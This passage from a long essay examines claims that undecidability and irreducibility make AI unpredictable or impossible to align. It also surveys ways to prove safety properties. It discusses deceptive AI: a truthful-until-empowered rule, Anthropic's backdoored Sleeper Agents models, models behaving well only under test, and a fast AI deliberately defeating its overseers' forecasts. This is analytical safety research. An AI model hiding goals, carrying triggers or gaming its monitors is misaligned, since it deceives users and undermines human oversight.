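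Because of the trilemma, a designer must choose what to give up. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, an AI must attach a proof of safety to each action before taking it. Checking the proofs can be fast, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complicated.

### AI systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita next considers a system that rewrites its own program, which he represents by a rule that turns each program into a successor. He assumes, among other conditions, that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe.

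From this he infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor. His own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input. The successor gives the original's answer for input 0 and never answers any other input. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The theorem still holds for this example because an algorithm would also have to determine whether the original program is safe, which the inference assumes we already know.

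The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor goes through the original program's outputs for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and answers a question only once it finds a 1. Timer always gives an answer, so it is safe in this sense, but its successor is safe if and only if T halts. So for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether a safe program will stay safe.

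A system can keep changing forever and still always give an output between 0 and 1, if every new version must pass its output through a step that keeps it in that range. Gumbau Mezquita concludes, however, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. He accepts that limiting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, but he regards this as a loss of some capacity for self-improvement. That loss need not be large, because a program that can output only 0 or 1 can still answer every yes-or-no question that any other program can answer.

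He also argues against having one AI supervise another, because a supervisor auditing a general AI would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This is a problem if the supervisor has to work out for itself everything the other system might do. But checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. The proof assistant Coq checked the five-state Busy Beaver proof but could not have found it. A supervisor that approves only what the other system can prove could be a simple program that people would need to verify only once.

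His result about testing is better supported. For any finite set of tests, some program passes all of them and fails on an untested input. An AI might therefore pass every test at every stage of its development and still be unsafe. But the result applies only to verifiers that look at a program's outputs on the tested inputs. A verifier that also reads the program can sometimes prove something about all its inputs. Gumbau Mezquita writes that whether any particular system has such a hidden failure is an empirical question.

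### From Gödel and Turing to inevitable misalignment

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*, makes the strongest claim of the four papers, that sufficiently general AI will inevitably be misaligned. The argument is that general intelligence requires a universal system, that the theorems of Gödel and Turing make the behaviour of universal systems undecidable and irreducible, and that such behaviour cannot be predicted or fully controlled. The proof is in the paper's separate supplementary information.

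The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* states that any AGI "must be computationally universal". The journal version only presumes that this is necessary. The assumption is a reasonable idealisation because a general problem-solver with unlimited scratch paper could follow any algorithm, but real systems have finite memory.

Even if the assumption is true, it does not support the conclusion, because universality makes only some questions about a system undecidable. For example, a program that runs any code but can only display the result is universal, yet we can easily prove that it never deletes a file. Universality is also far from enough for intelligence, since rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, is universal.

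Gödel's theorem doesn't show that a universal AI will be unpredictable. The argument that it does is that such an AI will meet statements its formal framework can neither prove nor refute, and will then have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which leads to unpredictable outcomes. But the theorem is about which statements have proofs, not about what a machine does when it can't find one. A program that searches for a proof for an hour and then prints "unknown" will meet many unprovable statements without doing anything surprising.

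Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast such systems with ones limited to Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement in this theory, and they call systems limited to it predictable. But a decidable system can still be hard to predict. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any algorithm for deciding statements in Presburger arithmetic takes, in the worst cases, time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

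The proof based on the halting problem is about whether an agent *converges*, meaning that its outputs for every input become stable as it keeps training or adapting:

1. Take any Turing machine M and input x, and build an agent that simulates M on x.
2. If M halts, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value. While M is still running, they keep changing.
3. The agent converges if and only if M halts on x.
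4. An algorithm that could always tell whether an agent converges would therefore solve the halting problem.

This shows that no algorithm can answer the question for all agents, including those built in this way. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend it to "any LLM AI agent" (any agent based on a large language model), as if the question were undecidable for each one separately. For some systems the answer is obvious. For example, a language model with fixed weights, running on deterministic software at temperature zero, always gives the same output for the same prompt.

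They also write that the same proof makes it impossible to steer an AI's behaviour. But anyone could steer the agent in their proof by ending the simulation after a million steps and making the agent give a constant answer from then on. The agent would then converge whether or not M halts. This works for the same reason that HaltHarm is easy to contain, because preventing a behaviour doesn't require predicting whether it would happen.

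Convergence also differs from alignment, since an agent might settle into stable but harmful behaviour, or keep changing its answers forever without doing any harm. The argument can easily avoid this problem, because Rice's theorem applies directly to any alignment property that depends on what a program computes. Inferring irreducibility from undecidability is harder to justify, because the proof doesn't establish how long any prediction takes. Some undecidable systems have shortcuts. For example, when the counter machine doubles a number, we can calculate the result without simulating each step.

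The final step of the argument, from undecidability to inevitable misalignment, is invalid. Alignment can be undecidable only if some sufficiently general AI systems are aligned and others are not. If all of them were misaligned, a checker that always answered "misaligned" would always be right, and alignment would be decidable.

King's College London, where the paper's senior author Hector Zenil works, describes a narrower conclusion in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*. According to this account, AI powerful enough to count as AGI will inevitably explore behaviours that nobody predicted or planned for, which makes "perfect guaranteed alignment" impossible. The word "guaranteed" makes this claim easier to defend, because a system can be aligned without anyone being able to guarantee it. But the proof shows only that no method can provide the guarantee for every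 system, which leaves open whether one particular system's alignment could be guaranteed.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also write that AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm humanity, and that the main risk is human misuse. They propose developing many AI systems with different goals so that no single one can dominate, which they call *agentic neurodivergence*. This could be a good idea even if the impossibility proof fails, so it needs its own evidence.

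That evidence comes from ten debates on ethical topics, with 1,029 comments. In one setup, a person tried to provoke commercial models such as ChatGPT. In the other, two open models had instructions to provoke other open models. Grouped by meaning, the open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters, while the commercial models' comments formed at most five. The researchers see this greater variety as a source of resilience. *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment* (Dolan, 2026), a news report, says the study provides evidence that competing agents help prevent any one system from gaining destructive dominance. But the agents only exchanged comments and had no means of gaining such dominance. The commercial models also kept to their positions under provocation, which the researchers attribute to their guardrails. This is hard to reconcile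 with their statement that attempts to enforce uniform alignment are "futile".

They also argue that if the agents' goals are unrelated, the probability of all of them becoming harmful at once falls exponentially with the number of agents. If each of three independent agents has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But the chance that at least one does is about 27%, and one may be enough to cause a disaster. The agents may also not be independent. The researchers suggest that the similarities between commercial models may come from shared biases in their training data.

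### What every trustworthy checker misses

The strongest conclusion that does follow from the halting problem is that no general checker exists for arbitrary programs. Suppose that a checker never approves a harmful program, though it may reject some harmless ones or give no answer. There is always a harmless program that it fails to approve, and we can construct one:

1. Write a program called Trap that contains the checker and runs it on Trap's own text. Trap does harm only if the checker approves it.
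2. If the checker approved Trap, Trap would do harm, and the checker would have approved a harmful program. By assumption, it never does that.
3. So the checker does not approve Trap, and Trap never does any harm.

This argument proves that Trap is harmless, so we could add Trap to the list of programs the checker approves. But the same construction would then produce a new program that the improved checker misses. The Busy Beaver deciders can also be improved, but every improved version will still miss some programs.

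A trustworthy checker therefore always rejects some harmless programs. This reduces usefulness but not safety, and the theorem doesn't determine how much usefulness is lost. Trap exists only to defeat its checker, and there is no reason to think that useful AI systems resemble it.

How much harmless code a checker refuses also depends on who chooses the program. A company that runs code from strangers or AI agents cannot choose what it receives, so it has to accept refusing some harmless code. A developer can write a program in a form that the checker can approve. The halting problem does not settle whether anyone can do this for a system as capable as today's largest language models.

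## Do irreducibility and superior intelligence make advanced AI impossible to anticipate?

People may never be able to forecast every step an advanced AI system takes, but the published arguments for this limit still allow them to forecast some of its properties, and often its results. Wolfram bases his argument on computational irreducibility, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, bases his on the idea that nobody can reliably guess the decisions of something more intelligent than themselves.

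### Wolfram on rules for AI

Wolfram thinks no list of principles can make AI do only what people expect. He told The Joe Walker Podcast in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm* (2023) that people who write laws and constraints for AI are wrong if they think they know everything that will follow, because "there will always be an unexpected consequence". In his view, some irreducible process will eventually do something nobody foresaw.

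He also told The Joe Walker Podcast that people disagree about what AI should be like, so mathematics can't define good behaviour. That problem is separate from irreducibility. He suggested drawing up a couple of hundred possible principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", and letting people choose among them. A commenter on *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that someone must also make the AI keep to the chosen principles.

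Wolfram said in a 2024 *Reason* interview, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, that people could restrict an AI until it did only what they could predict, but then it "can't do very much". He gave his reasons at length in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026). He argues that if you could completely foresee what a program would do, you could write down its results without running it. So a program worth running must do something you can't foresee, and by his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a program with one unforeseeable part usually has many. He thinks that training a neural network puts together pieces of irreducible computation that nobody designed, so the network can always behave in a way nobody expected.

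His examples are Turing machines that seem to add 1 to a number. One with three internal states gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20. Another with four states is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

These examples show that a simple program can pass many tests and still fail. But we can sometimes prove that a program will never fail, and Wolfram himself proves that some of his machines always add 1 correctly. The simplest have two states, and the proof uses mathematical induction, which covers every input at once.

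Another of his examples separates the details of a computation from its result. A cellular automaton with three colours should turn a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. For one such rule, the pattern inside the block is complicated, and the time it takes to settle varies in a way that looks random. Yet Wolfram shows that the rule always doubles the block:

1. A white layer at the edge of the complicated pattern either stays where it is or moves left, so the pattern can't spread.
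2. The layer could stop moving for good only if the pattern inside it died out.
3. The rule that governs the inside never lets the pattern die out, so the layer keeps moving until the whole block settles.

For another rule that looks much the same, Wolfram found no failure in any block up to n = 100,000, but he has no proof that there will never be one. So finding out which properties of a system are predictable requires studying that particular system.

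Wolfram accepts that people can rule out bugs of a particular kind if the property they want lies in one of his pockets of reducibility. But he writes that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything "computationally significant". A program that looks for factors is a counterexample. It divides a number by 2, 3, 4 and so on, prints the first divisor it finds, and prints "prime" if it reaches the square root without finding one. A short proof shows that the program is right for every number, but the proof doesn't give its answer for a particular 30-digit number. The program is still worth running because finding that answer takes a calculation, whether by this method or a faster one.

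An "unexpected consequence" can also mean either something nobody foresaw or something the rules forbid. Suppose an AI agent has a payment card with a £100 limit, which the bank's software enforces. The agent might buy something its owner never imagined, but it can't spend £101, however it reasons. Wolfram's claim is plausible if it means that AI systems will do surprising things that their rules allow. Irreducibility doesn't imply that they will break every rule.

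Surprises that the rules permit don't require irreducibility either. When England taxed houses by their number of windows, many owners bricked up some of theirs. The tax law left this gap even though the owners' response was easy to predict. AI principles can have similar gaps even if the AI is simple and completely predictable.

Wolfram does not always separate irreducibility from undecidability. He does so in *What Is Ruliology?* (January 2026), named after his word for the study of what simple rules do. Finding out what happens in one case may take an irreducible amount of work, while a question about infinite time may be formally undecidable. His essay on bugs combines the two ideas, because whether a program has any bug is a question about infinitely many inputs. For a real AI system, whose memory and inputs are limited, that question is intractable but not undecidable.

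### Does alignment need impossible predictions?

A LessWrong post, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, argues that aligning an AI with human values requires predicting some of its behaviour, and that such predictions may be impossible. It condenses a longer article written with Max Hellriegel Holderbaum. The post begins with the idea of a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Many people hope to avoid predicting an AI's actions by giving it the right utility function. The post considers three accounts of what a utility function is:

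- It may summarise what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits like carrots. Then knowing it already means being able to predict behaviour.
- It may be something the system learns in training. Then researchers have to find out what it learned, either by running the system, which could be dangerous, or by predicting it in some other way.
- Engineers may build it in directly. The post dismisses this as a fantasy, because current systems contain no such function apart from the one that scores them during training.

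This part of the argument is persuasive. Developers who train a model on human ratings still don't know how it will behave in situations the ratings didn't cover. GPT-4o's excessive flattery came from this kind of gap between the training signal and what OpenAI wanted.

But the predictions alignment needs can be quite general. A developer may need to know that a system won't deceive its users without needing to know which words it will use. The post itself calls only for predicting "some aspects" of the behaviour.

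The second part of the argument, like the containment proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, relies on the halting problem, but it covers any behaviour, not only harm. The post also includes an objection to its own argument. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators.

It replies that the burden of proof now falls on AI researchers, who must at least show that their system won't run arbitrary Turing machines, because its behaviour would otherwise "escape our predictive grasp". This isn't enough to show that alignment is impossible, because a system that runs arbitrary code can still be unable to act on the result. The burden of proof also doesn't depend on undecidability. Drug makers, for example, have to show that a new drug is safe even though nobody thinks its safety is undecidable.

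The post concludes that people should take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence is inherently unsafe and that nobody should build it. It compares AI with fire, which people made safe by working out where to use it, not by changing fire itself. That could be good advice for any technology that people don't fully understand, but whether it is depends on how much they can find out about a given system, and the halting problem doesn't determine that.

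### Yampolskiy's proof

The introduction of Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites Rice's theorem, Wolfram's irreducibility and Moore's work on undecidable physical systems, one after another. It defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof that follows uses none of the three results:

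1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person. This is a contradiction, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The argument does not depend on undecidability, chaos or computational irreducibility, so it would apply just as well to a system that was simple to simulate.

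The argument's first weakness is that it works only if "accurately predict" means predicting every decision. A beginner can often guess a grandmaster's next move when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece, but that doesn't make the beginner a grandmaster. Similarly, a small language model can guess most of the next words that a much larger one will choose. So the contradiction shows at most that a person will mispredict some decisions, not how many or how important they are.

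The step from making the same decisions to being equally intelligent fails when the predictor has help. If a chess program makes no random choices, anyone with a copy can predict its moves by running the copy on the same position and letting it search equally far. This doesn't make the person better at chess. If "intelligent" refers to what people can do unaided, the third step is wrong, because a person with a copy can match the program's decisions without being as intelligent as it is. If it includes what they can do with their tools, the fourth step is wrong, because a person with a copy of a superintelligence has the same abilities as the superintelligence.

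Running a copy has practical limits that the proof doesn't cover. A copy of a dangerous system may also be dangerous. The copy needs the same input as the original, so it can't forecast a response to an event that nobody has foreseen. If there is no shortcut, the copy gives its answer before the original only if it starts earlier or runs on faster hardware, so irreducibility would limit how early we could get a prediction.

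Yampolskiy's argument resembles one by Karl Popper, which the interviewer put to Wolfram on The Joe Walker Podcast. Popper held that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future knowledge, and anyone who could predict tomorrow's inventions would already have invented them. Wolfram wasn't sure he agreed, because irreducibility concerns cases where we know the rules and still don't know what will happen. Popper's argument works well for the content of an invention, since a full description of a new vaccine is enough to make it. But someone can reasonably forecast that chemists will find a better battery within ten years without knowing what it will contain.

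Brcic and Yampolskiy later classified dozens of such results in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). They mark Yampolskiy's proof about superhuman AI as not fully rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They list it among the limits on induction (drawing general conclusions from limited experience) and put Rice's theorem in a separate group of limits on deduction, so they don't treat the proof as a consequence of undecidability.

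In the 2019 paper, Yampolskiy also concedes that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that are better than chance. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that a coarse description of an irreducible system can be predictable. He adds that people can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between.

These concessions are hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". For example, a weak player can't predict a chess program's moves but can be certain they will all be legal if the program chooses only from a list of legal moves. Safety might depend on properties like this, so he would also need to argue that the safety of an advanced AI depends on its exact actions.

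### Vingean uncertainty

Chess also shows how unpredictable moves can lead to a predictable result. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Yampolskiy points out that its developers didn't know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win.

Under *Vingean uncertainty*, we can't predict a more capable agent's exact actions but can still predict their outcome. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In a 1993 essay, he described how writers who tried to imagine technology far ahead felt "an opaque wall across the future" once it might include minds greater than their own. An article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, turned this into a more hopeful claim. According to the article, which Yampolskiy quotes, the more intelligent a program is, the less confident we become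 about its exact actions and the more confident about "the final outcome of those actions". The article rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings more intelligent than us.

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea, asked what it could mean to believe that Kasparov plays better chess than another grandmaster, when a weak player would guess the same next move for either of them. He answered that the belief lets the weak player predict the outcome of the game, a win for Kasparov.

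Uncertainty about Kasparov's moves is different from uncertainty about a dice throw. Suppose you assign a probability to each of his possible moves, and a machine then plays in his place by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. Its moves would be about as hard for you to predict as his, but it would play no better than your guesses and would lose to a strong opponent.

Chess ratings put numbers on forecasts of this kind. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

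expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points higher about 99%. Ratings depend only on the results of past games, so a forecaster can use the formula without understanding the moves. Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. That may be right for the moves, but a larger gap makes the result less surprising.

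To predict an outcome in this way, a forecaster most needs to know what the agent wants. A grandmaster who is letting a child win will play moves that an onlooker can't predict, and will lose the game. The forecaster also needs to know that the agent is capable enough to overcome the obstacles it faces, and that its goal is possible. Another passage that Yampolskiy quotes gives an example from chemistry, whose rules we know well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

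Even then, the goal determines only part of the outcome. Someone who knows that a chess program will win can't tell whether it will sacrifice a knight on the way, which matters if they care about the knight. Yampolskiy similarly writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. An AI might do exactly what someone asked and still cause serious harm.

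Some forecasts need less information about goals. The Arbital article says that if we found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could guess that it was moving energy around for some purpose, without knowing what the purpose was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested predicting the long-run future from the values of the people who create the first superintelligence. That forecast assumes they will succeed in giving it their values, which is the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

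Vingean uncertainty doesn't make prediction easy. We know a chess program's goal because the rules define winning and its developers built it to win. But people have to infer a general AI system's goal from its training and behavior, and "Taming the Fire of Intelligence" is right that this requires some prediction too.

The same problem arises when designers use one AI system to build another. Yampolskiy quotes *Vinge's Principle*, Arbital's name for the idea that an agent designing a more capable agent, or rewriting its own code, must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who studied this problem mathematically, wrote that inspecting such an agent's design may still let us predict the consequences of running it.

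An agent can also be hard to predict without being more intelligent than its observers. A system that is worse than people overall might still surprise them by searching through options they find difficult to think about. The Arbital article on *cognitive uncontainability* includes this case and describes a stronger form, in which an agent knows facts that we don't and wins with a strategy that we couldn't recognise as successful even if we saw it in advance. We may then misjudge what is possible, so even a forecast based on the agent's goal could fail.

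### Forecasts that the agent can read

A prediction can also fail because the agent learns of it. If I announce that you will choose the left-hand door and you want to prove me wrong, you can choose the right-hand one. Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts, but this argument requires only an agent that can read a forecast and act on it.

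In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that an agent can defy a prediction even when the prediction is kept secret from it. If the agent wants to be unpredictable and has the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor, it can work out the prediction and do something else. This became known as the *paradox of predictability*, because it seems to show that even a deterministic agent can be unpredictable to someone who knows everything about it.

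David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the agent both have enough time to finish their calculations. Each has to work through the other's calculation as part of its own, so either can have enough time if the other has less, but they can't both have enough. The paradox therefore doesn't rule out successful prediction by a predictor with more computing time than the agent. But it suggests that an AI system that thinks much faster than its overseers, and knows how they make their forecasts, could deliberately make those forecasts wrong.

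The physicist Seth Lloyd applied similar reasoning to an agent predicting itself in *A Turing test for free will* (2012). He considers *deciders*, which are any systems that take in information and reach a decision. He shows that any general method for predicting the decisions of deciders with a time limit must, in some cases, take longer than the deciders themselves, as the time hierarchy theorem would suggest. His test asks four questions:

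1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by recursive reasoning, in which later steps can build on the results of earlier ones without a fixed limit?
3. Can I model, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that they have free will. The test doesn't establish whether that belief is true. An AI agent that reasons at length and models its own behaviour could meet the same conditions. If so, asking it what it will do would not always be a reliable way to predict its behaviour, even if it answered honestly.

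Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey also covers a series of papers by the physicist David Wolpert on limits to how well two devices in the same universe can predict or control each other. Like Lloyd's result, these limits rule out perfect prediction in general, but they don't show that a predictor will usually be wrong.

A published forecast can also come true even when people react to it, if the published number already allows for their reaction. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed this for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for forecasts of economic variables such as prices.

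Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so she loses half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecast is P%, she gets:

f(P) = 60 − ½(P − 50)

If a pollster publishes 60%, the result will be 55%, and if she publishes 55%, the result will be 57.5%. But if she publishes 56⅔%, the result will be exactly 56⅔%. A value P that the reaction leaves unchanged, so that f(P) = P, is called a *fixed point*.

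A fixed point must exist whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Because the outcome must be between 0% and 100%, the difference f(P) − P is zero or positive when P is 0, and zero or negative when P is 100. The difference changes without jumping, so it must be zero for some P from 0 to 100. Simon used a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this result to several quantities at once.

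To find the right number, forecasters have to know the reaction f, which the theorem doesn't give them. There may also be more than one fixed point. If depositors believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a forecast that it will survive may also come true, so a forecaster who can choose between the two is partly choosing the outcome.

Scriven's contrary agent has no fixed point, because its reaction jumps. It goes right if you predict left, and left if you predict right. Giving a probability sometimes helps. If the agent reads a forecast that it will go left with probability p, and then goes left with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is correct, though not very informative. But if it always goes right when p is at least 50% and left when p is lower, no forecast is correct. Its actual probability of going left is always 0% or 100%, but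 it goes left if the forecast is 0% and right if the forecast is 100%.

These results concern agents that react to a forecast. Telling a chess program that it will probably win doesn't give it a reason to lose. A prisoner who reads that he will be in his cell at midnight can't prove the forecast wrong if the door is locked. An AI system can react to a secret forecast only if it can work out what the forecast says. But publishing a forecast complicates predicting an AI by running a copy, because the copy must then read the forecast before the forecaster has finished making it.

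### Tests that fit more than one hypothesis

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses a different argument to show that nobody can know whether an AI system is aligned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he summarises a proof that he had published in the journal *AI & Society*. Researchers can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations that it might face, and infinitely many rules fit any finite set of results. He compares two of them:

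- Tell humans the truth.
- Tell humans the truth until I gain power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve my goals.

A model following either rule would behave the same way before that date, so no earlier test could distinguish the two rules. The date has passed, but the argument applies equally to any later date.

This limit on evidence doesn't depend on how hard the model is to compute. A program that follows the second rule could be very short, and anyone who read it could see at once what it would do, even though no one could tell from its answers alone. The program need not involve chaos, irreducibility or undecidability.

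Arvan calls the number of possible prompts uncountable, but finite pieces of text can be listed one after another, so they are countable, and there are only finitely many if their length is limited. Even then, there are far too many to test them all.

The main reply is that his argument would apply to everything people learn from experience. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but people still have good reason to expect the next one to be green. If rival hypotheses were enough to rule out knowledge, nobody could know that a bridge will hold tomorrow or that a friend is honest.

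Arvan's own remedy faces the same objection. He thinks the only way to get AI to behave adequately is to use what works on people, such as policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next year.

Having infinitely many rival hypotheses doesn't make them likely. Suppose the first has a probability of one in 1,000, and each of the others is half as likely as the one before. Together they have a probability of only 0.2%. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe similar conditions for the *no free lunch* theorems, according to which all methods of learning from data perform equally well on average. The theorems assume that every possible problem is equally likely. When the problems have more structure, some methods do better than others.

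So how worried people should be depends on how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only under test. Arvan's case differs from Goodman's because an emerald has no reason to change colour on a particular date, while an AI with the wrong goals could have a reason to hide them until it had more power. He also points out that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Such a model could behave well only under test, just as some employees work hard only when the manager is in the room.

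In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built language models that act much like Arvan's example. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But the researchers put it there deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such behaviour would appear by accident.

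Testers can also choose their tests to make a hidden failure easier to find. Wolfram's machine that is right for inputs 0 to 14 and wrong at 15 is also wrong for every later number whose binary form ends in 1111, which is one number in 16. A tester who tries the inputs in order might stop at 14 and see no failure, but one who tries 100 large random numbers has a 99.8% chance of finding a failure. Random tests don't help when the failure is triggered by something testers can't reproduce, such as the model really having power over people.

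The other way to distinguish the hypotheses is to look inside the system. Wolfram watched one of his machines run and found that it fails when a number ends in 111, because its head then writes extra digits on the way back across the tape. Arvan objects that research on the insides of language models also relies on a small sample of situations. That is a fair criticism of research that only records how a model's internal numbers respond to selected prompts, but it doesn't apply to a proof from the program itself, like the ones for Wolfram's two-state machines. Nobody can yet prove in this way that a large language model is honest.

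Some evidence is stronger than a sample of a model's behaviour but weaker than a proof, and it can raise or lower the probability that the model has a hidden rule. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, without showing it any examples of the trigger. It could almost always detect when the models were about to switch to the bad behaviour. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they had built the models, and that a model that had learned to deceive on its own might not have one.

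## What can be guaranteed about a system that cannot be forecast?

We can prove that a system will never do a certain thing even if nobody can forecast what it will do. The proof has to cover every step the system could take, but we don't need to know which one it will take.

### A heater controlled by rule 30

Suppose a heater starts at 1,000 watts and its power must stay between 700 and 1,300 watts. Each minute, a computer reads the next cell in the centre column of rule 30's triangle and proposes a setting 100 watts higher if the cell is black or 100 watts lower if it is white. A short piece of code called a *clamp* passes on any proposed setting within the range and replaces any other with the nearer limit.

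The column begins 1101110011, so the first ten settings are 1,100, 1,200, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300, 1,300, 1,200, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300. In the sixth minute the proposal was 1,400 watts, and the clamp cut it to 1,300. Nobody knows a way to find the setting in minute one million that is much cheaper than running rule 30 for a million rows. But a short proof shows that the setting never leaves the range:

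1. The setting starts at 1,000 watts, which is in the range.
2. Whatever number the computer proposes, the clamp's output is between 700 and 1,300 watts.
3. So the setting is in the range after every step, and being in the range is an invariant.

This proof doesn't depend on rule 30, so it would still hold if the proposals came from coin tosses, a language model or someone trying to start a fire. It does assume that the clamp runs as written, that only the clamp's output reaches the heater, and that the clamp has a fallback, such as keeping the old setting, for when no proposal arrives.

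The proof does not show that the room stays warm, because a heater stuck at 700 watts all winter would also satisfy the proven property. To prove something about the room, we need a model of both the room and the controller.

### Barrier certificates

Suppose it is 0°C outside and the room loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. At 26°C the room loses 1,300 watts, the most the heater can supply, so it can't get warmer. At 14°C it loses 700 watts, the least the heater supplies, so it can't get colder. A room that starts between 14°C and 26°C therefore stays in that range, whatever rule 30 does.

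A *barrier certificate* is a general form of this argument for systems that change continuously. It is a formula that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- The number is zero or less in every starting state.
- The number is above zero in every forbidden state.
- Wherever the number is zero or more, it doesn't rise as the system moves.

The system can then never reach a forbidden state, because the number would have to rise above zero on the way. For the room, the formula (T − 20)² − 36 works, where T is the temperature in °C. It is zero at 14°C and 26°C and negative in between. Lorenz's proof that his chaotic model stays inside a ball works the same way, but uses the squared distance from a chosen point instead of this formula.

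The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If it is −10°C outside, the same heater can keep the room only between 4°C and 16°C. If someone opens a window and doubles the heat loss, the original proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the room.

### Programs that always halt

Another way to get a guarantee is to restrict the programming language. In some languages, a program can repeat a block of instructions only a number of times fixed before the block starts, so every program halts. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, applies a similar restriction to its functions, so they never run forever.

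A language in which every program halts can't express every program that always halts. For example, it can't express its own interpreter, a program that runs any of the language's programs on any input. If it could, you could write a program that takes a program's text, runs that program on that same text, and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this new program would have to output its own answer plus 1, which is impossible. So designers who choose such a language give up some useful programs.

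### Proofs that travel with a program

In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, which lets someone safely run a program from a stranger:

1. The receiver publishes a rule, for example that a program may read only the memory it has been given.
2. The sender supplies a program and a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The receiver's software works out from the program's text exactly what the proof must establish, and checks each step.
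4. If any step fails, the program doesn't run.

The receiver only has to check the proof, not find it or trust the sender. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof. Like every trustworthy checker, the receiver's software will reject some harmless programs.

Gumbau Mezquita points out that if an AI system rewrites itself and the new version starts work before the check has finished, an unchecked system is acting in the meantime. Designers can avoid this by making the system wait, which adds some delay.

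### Checking the answer

Sometimes it is enough to check a system's answer without knowing how the system found it. If a program outputs proposed factors of a 30-digit number, anyone can check them by multiplying them. The checker needs no proof about the program, which could be a neural network that nobody understands. Verifiable delay functions use the same idea for results that take a long time to compute.

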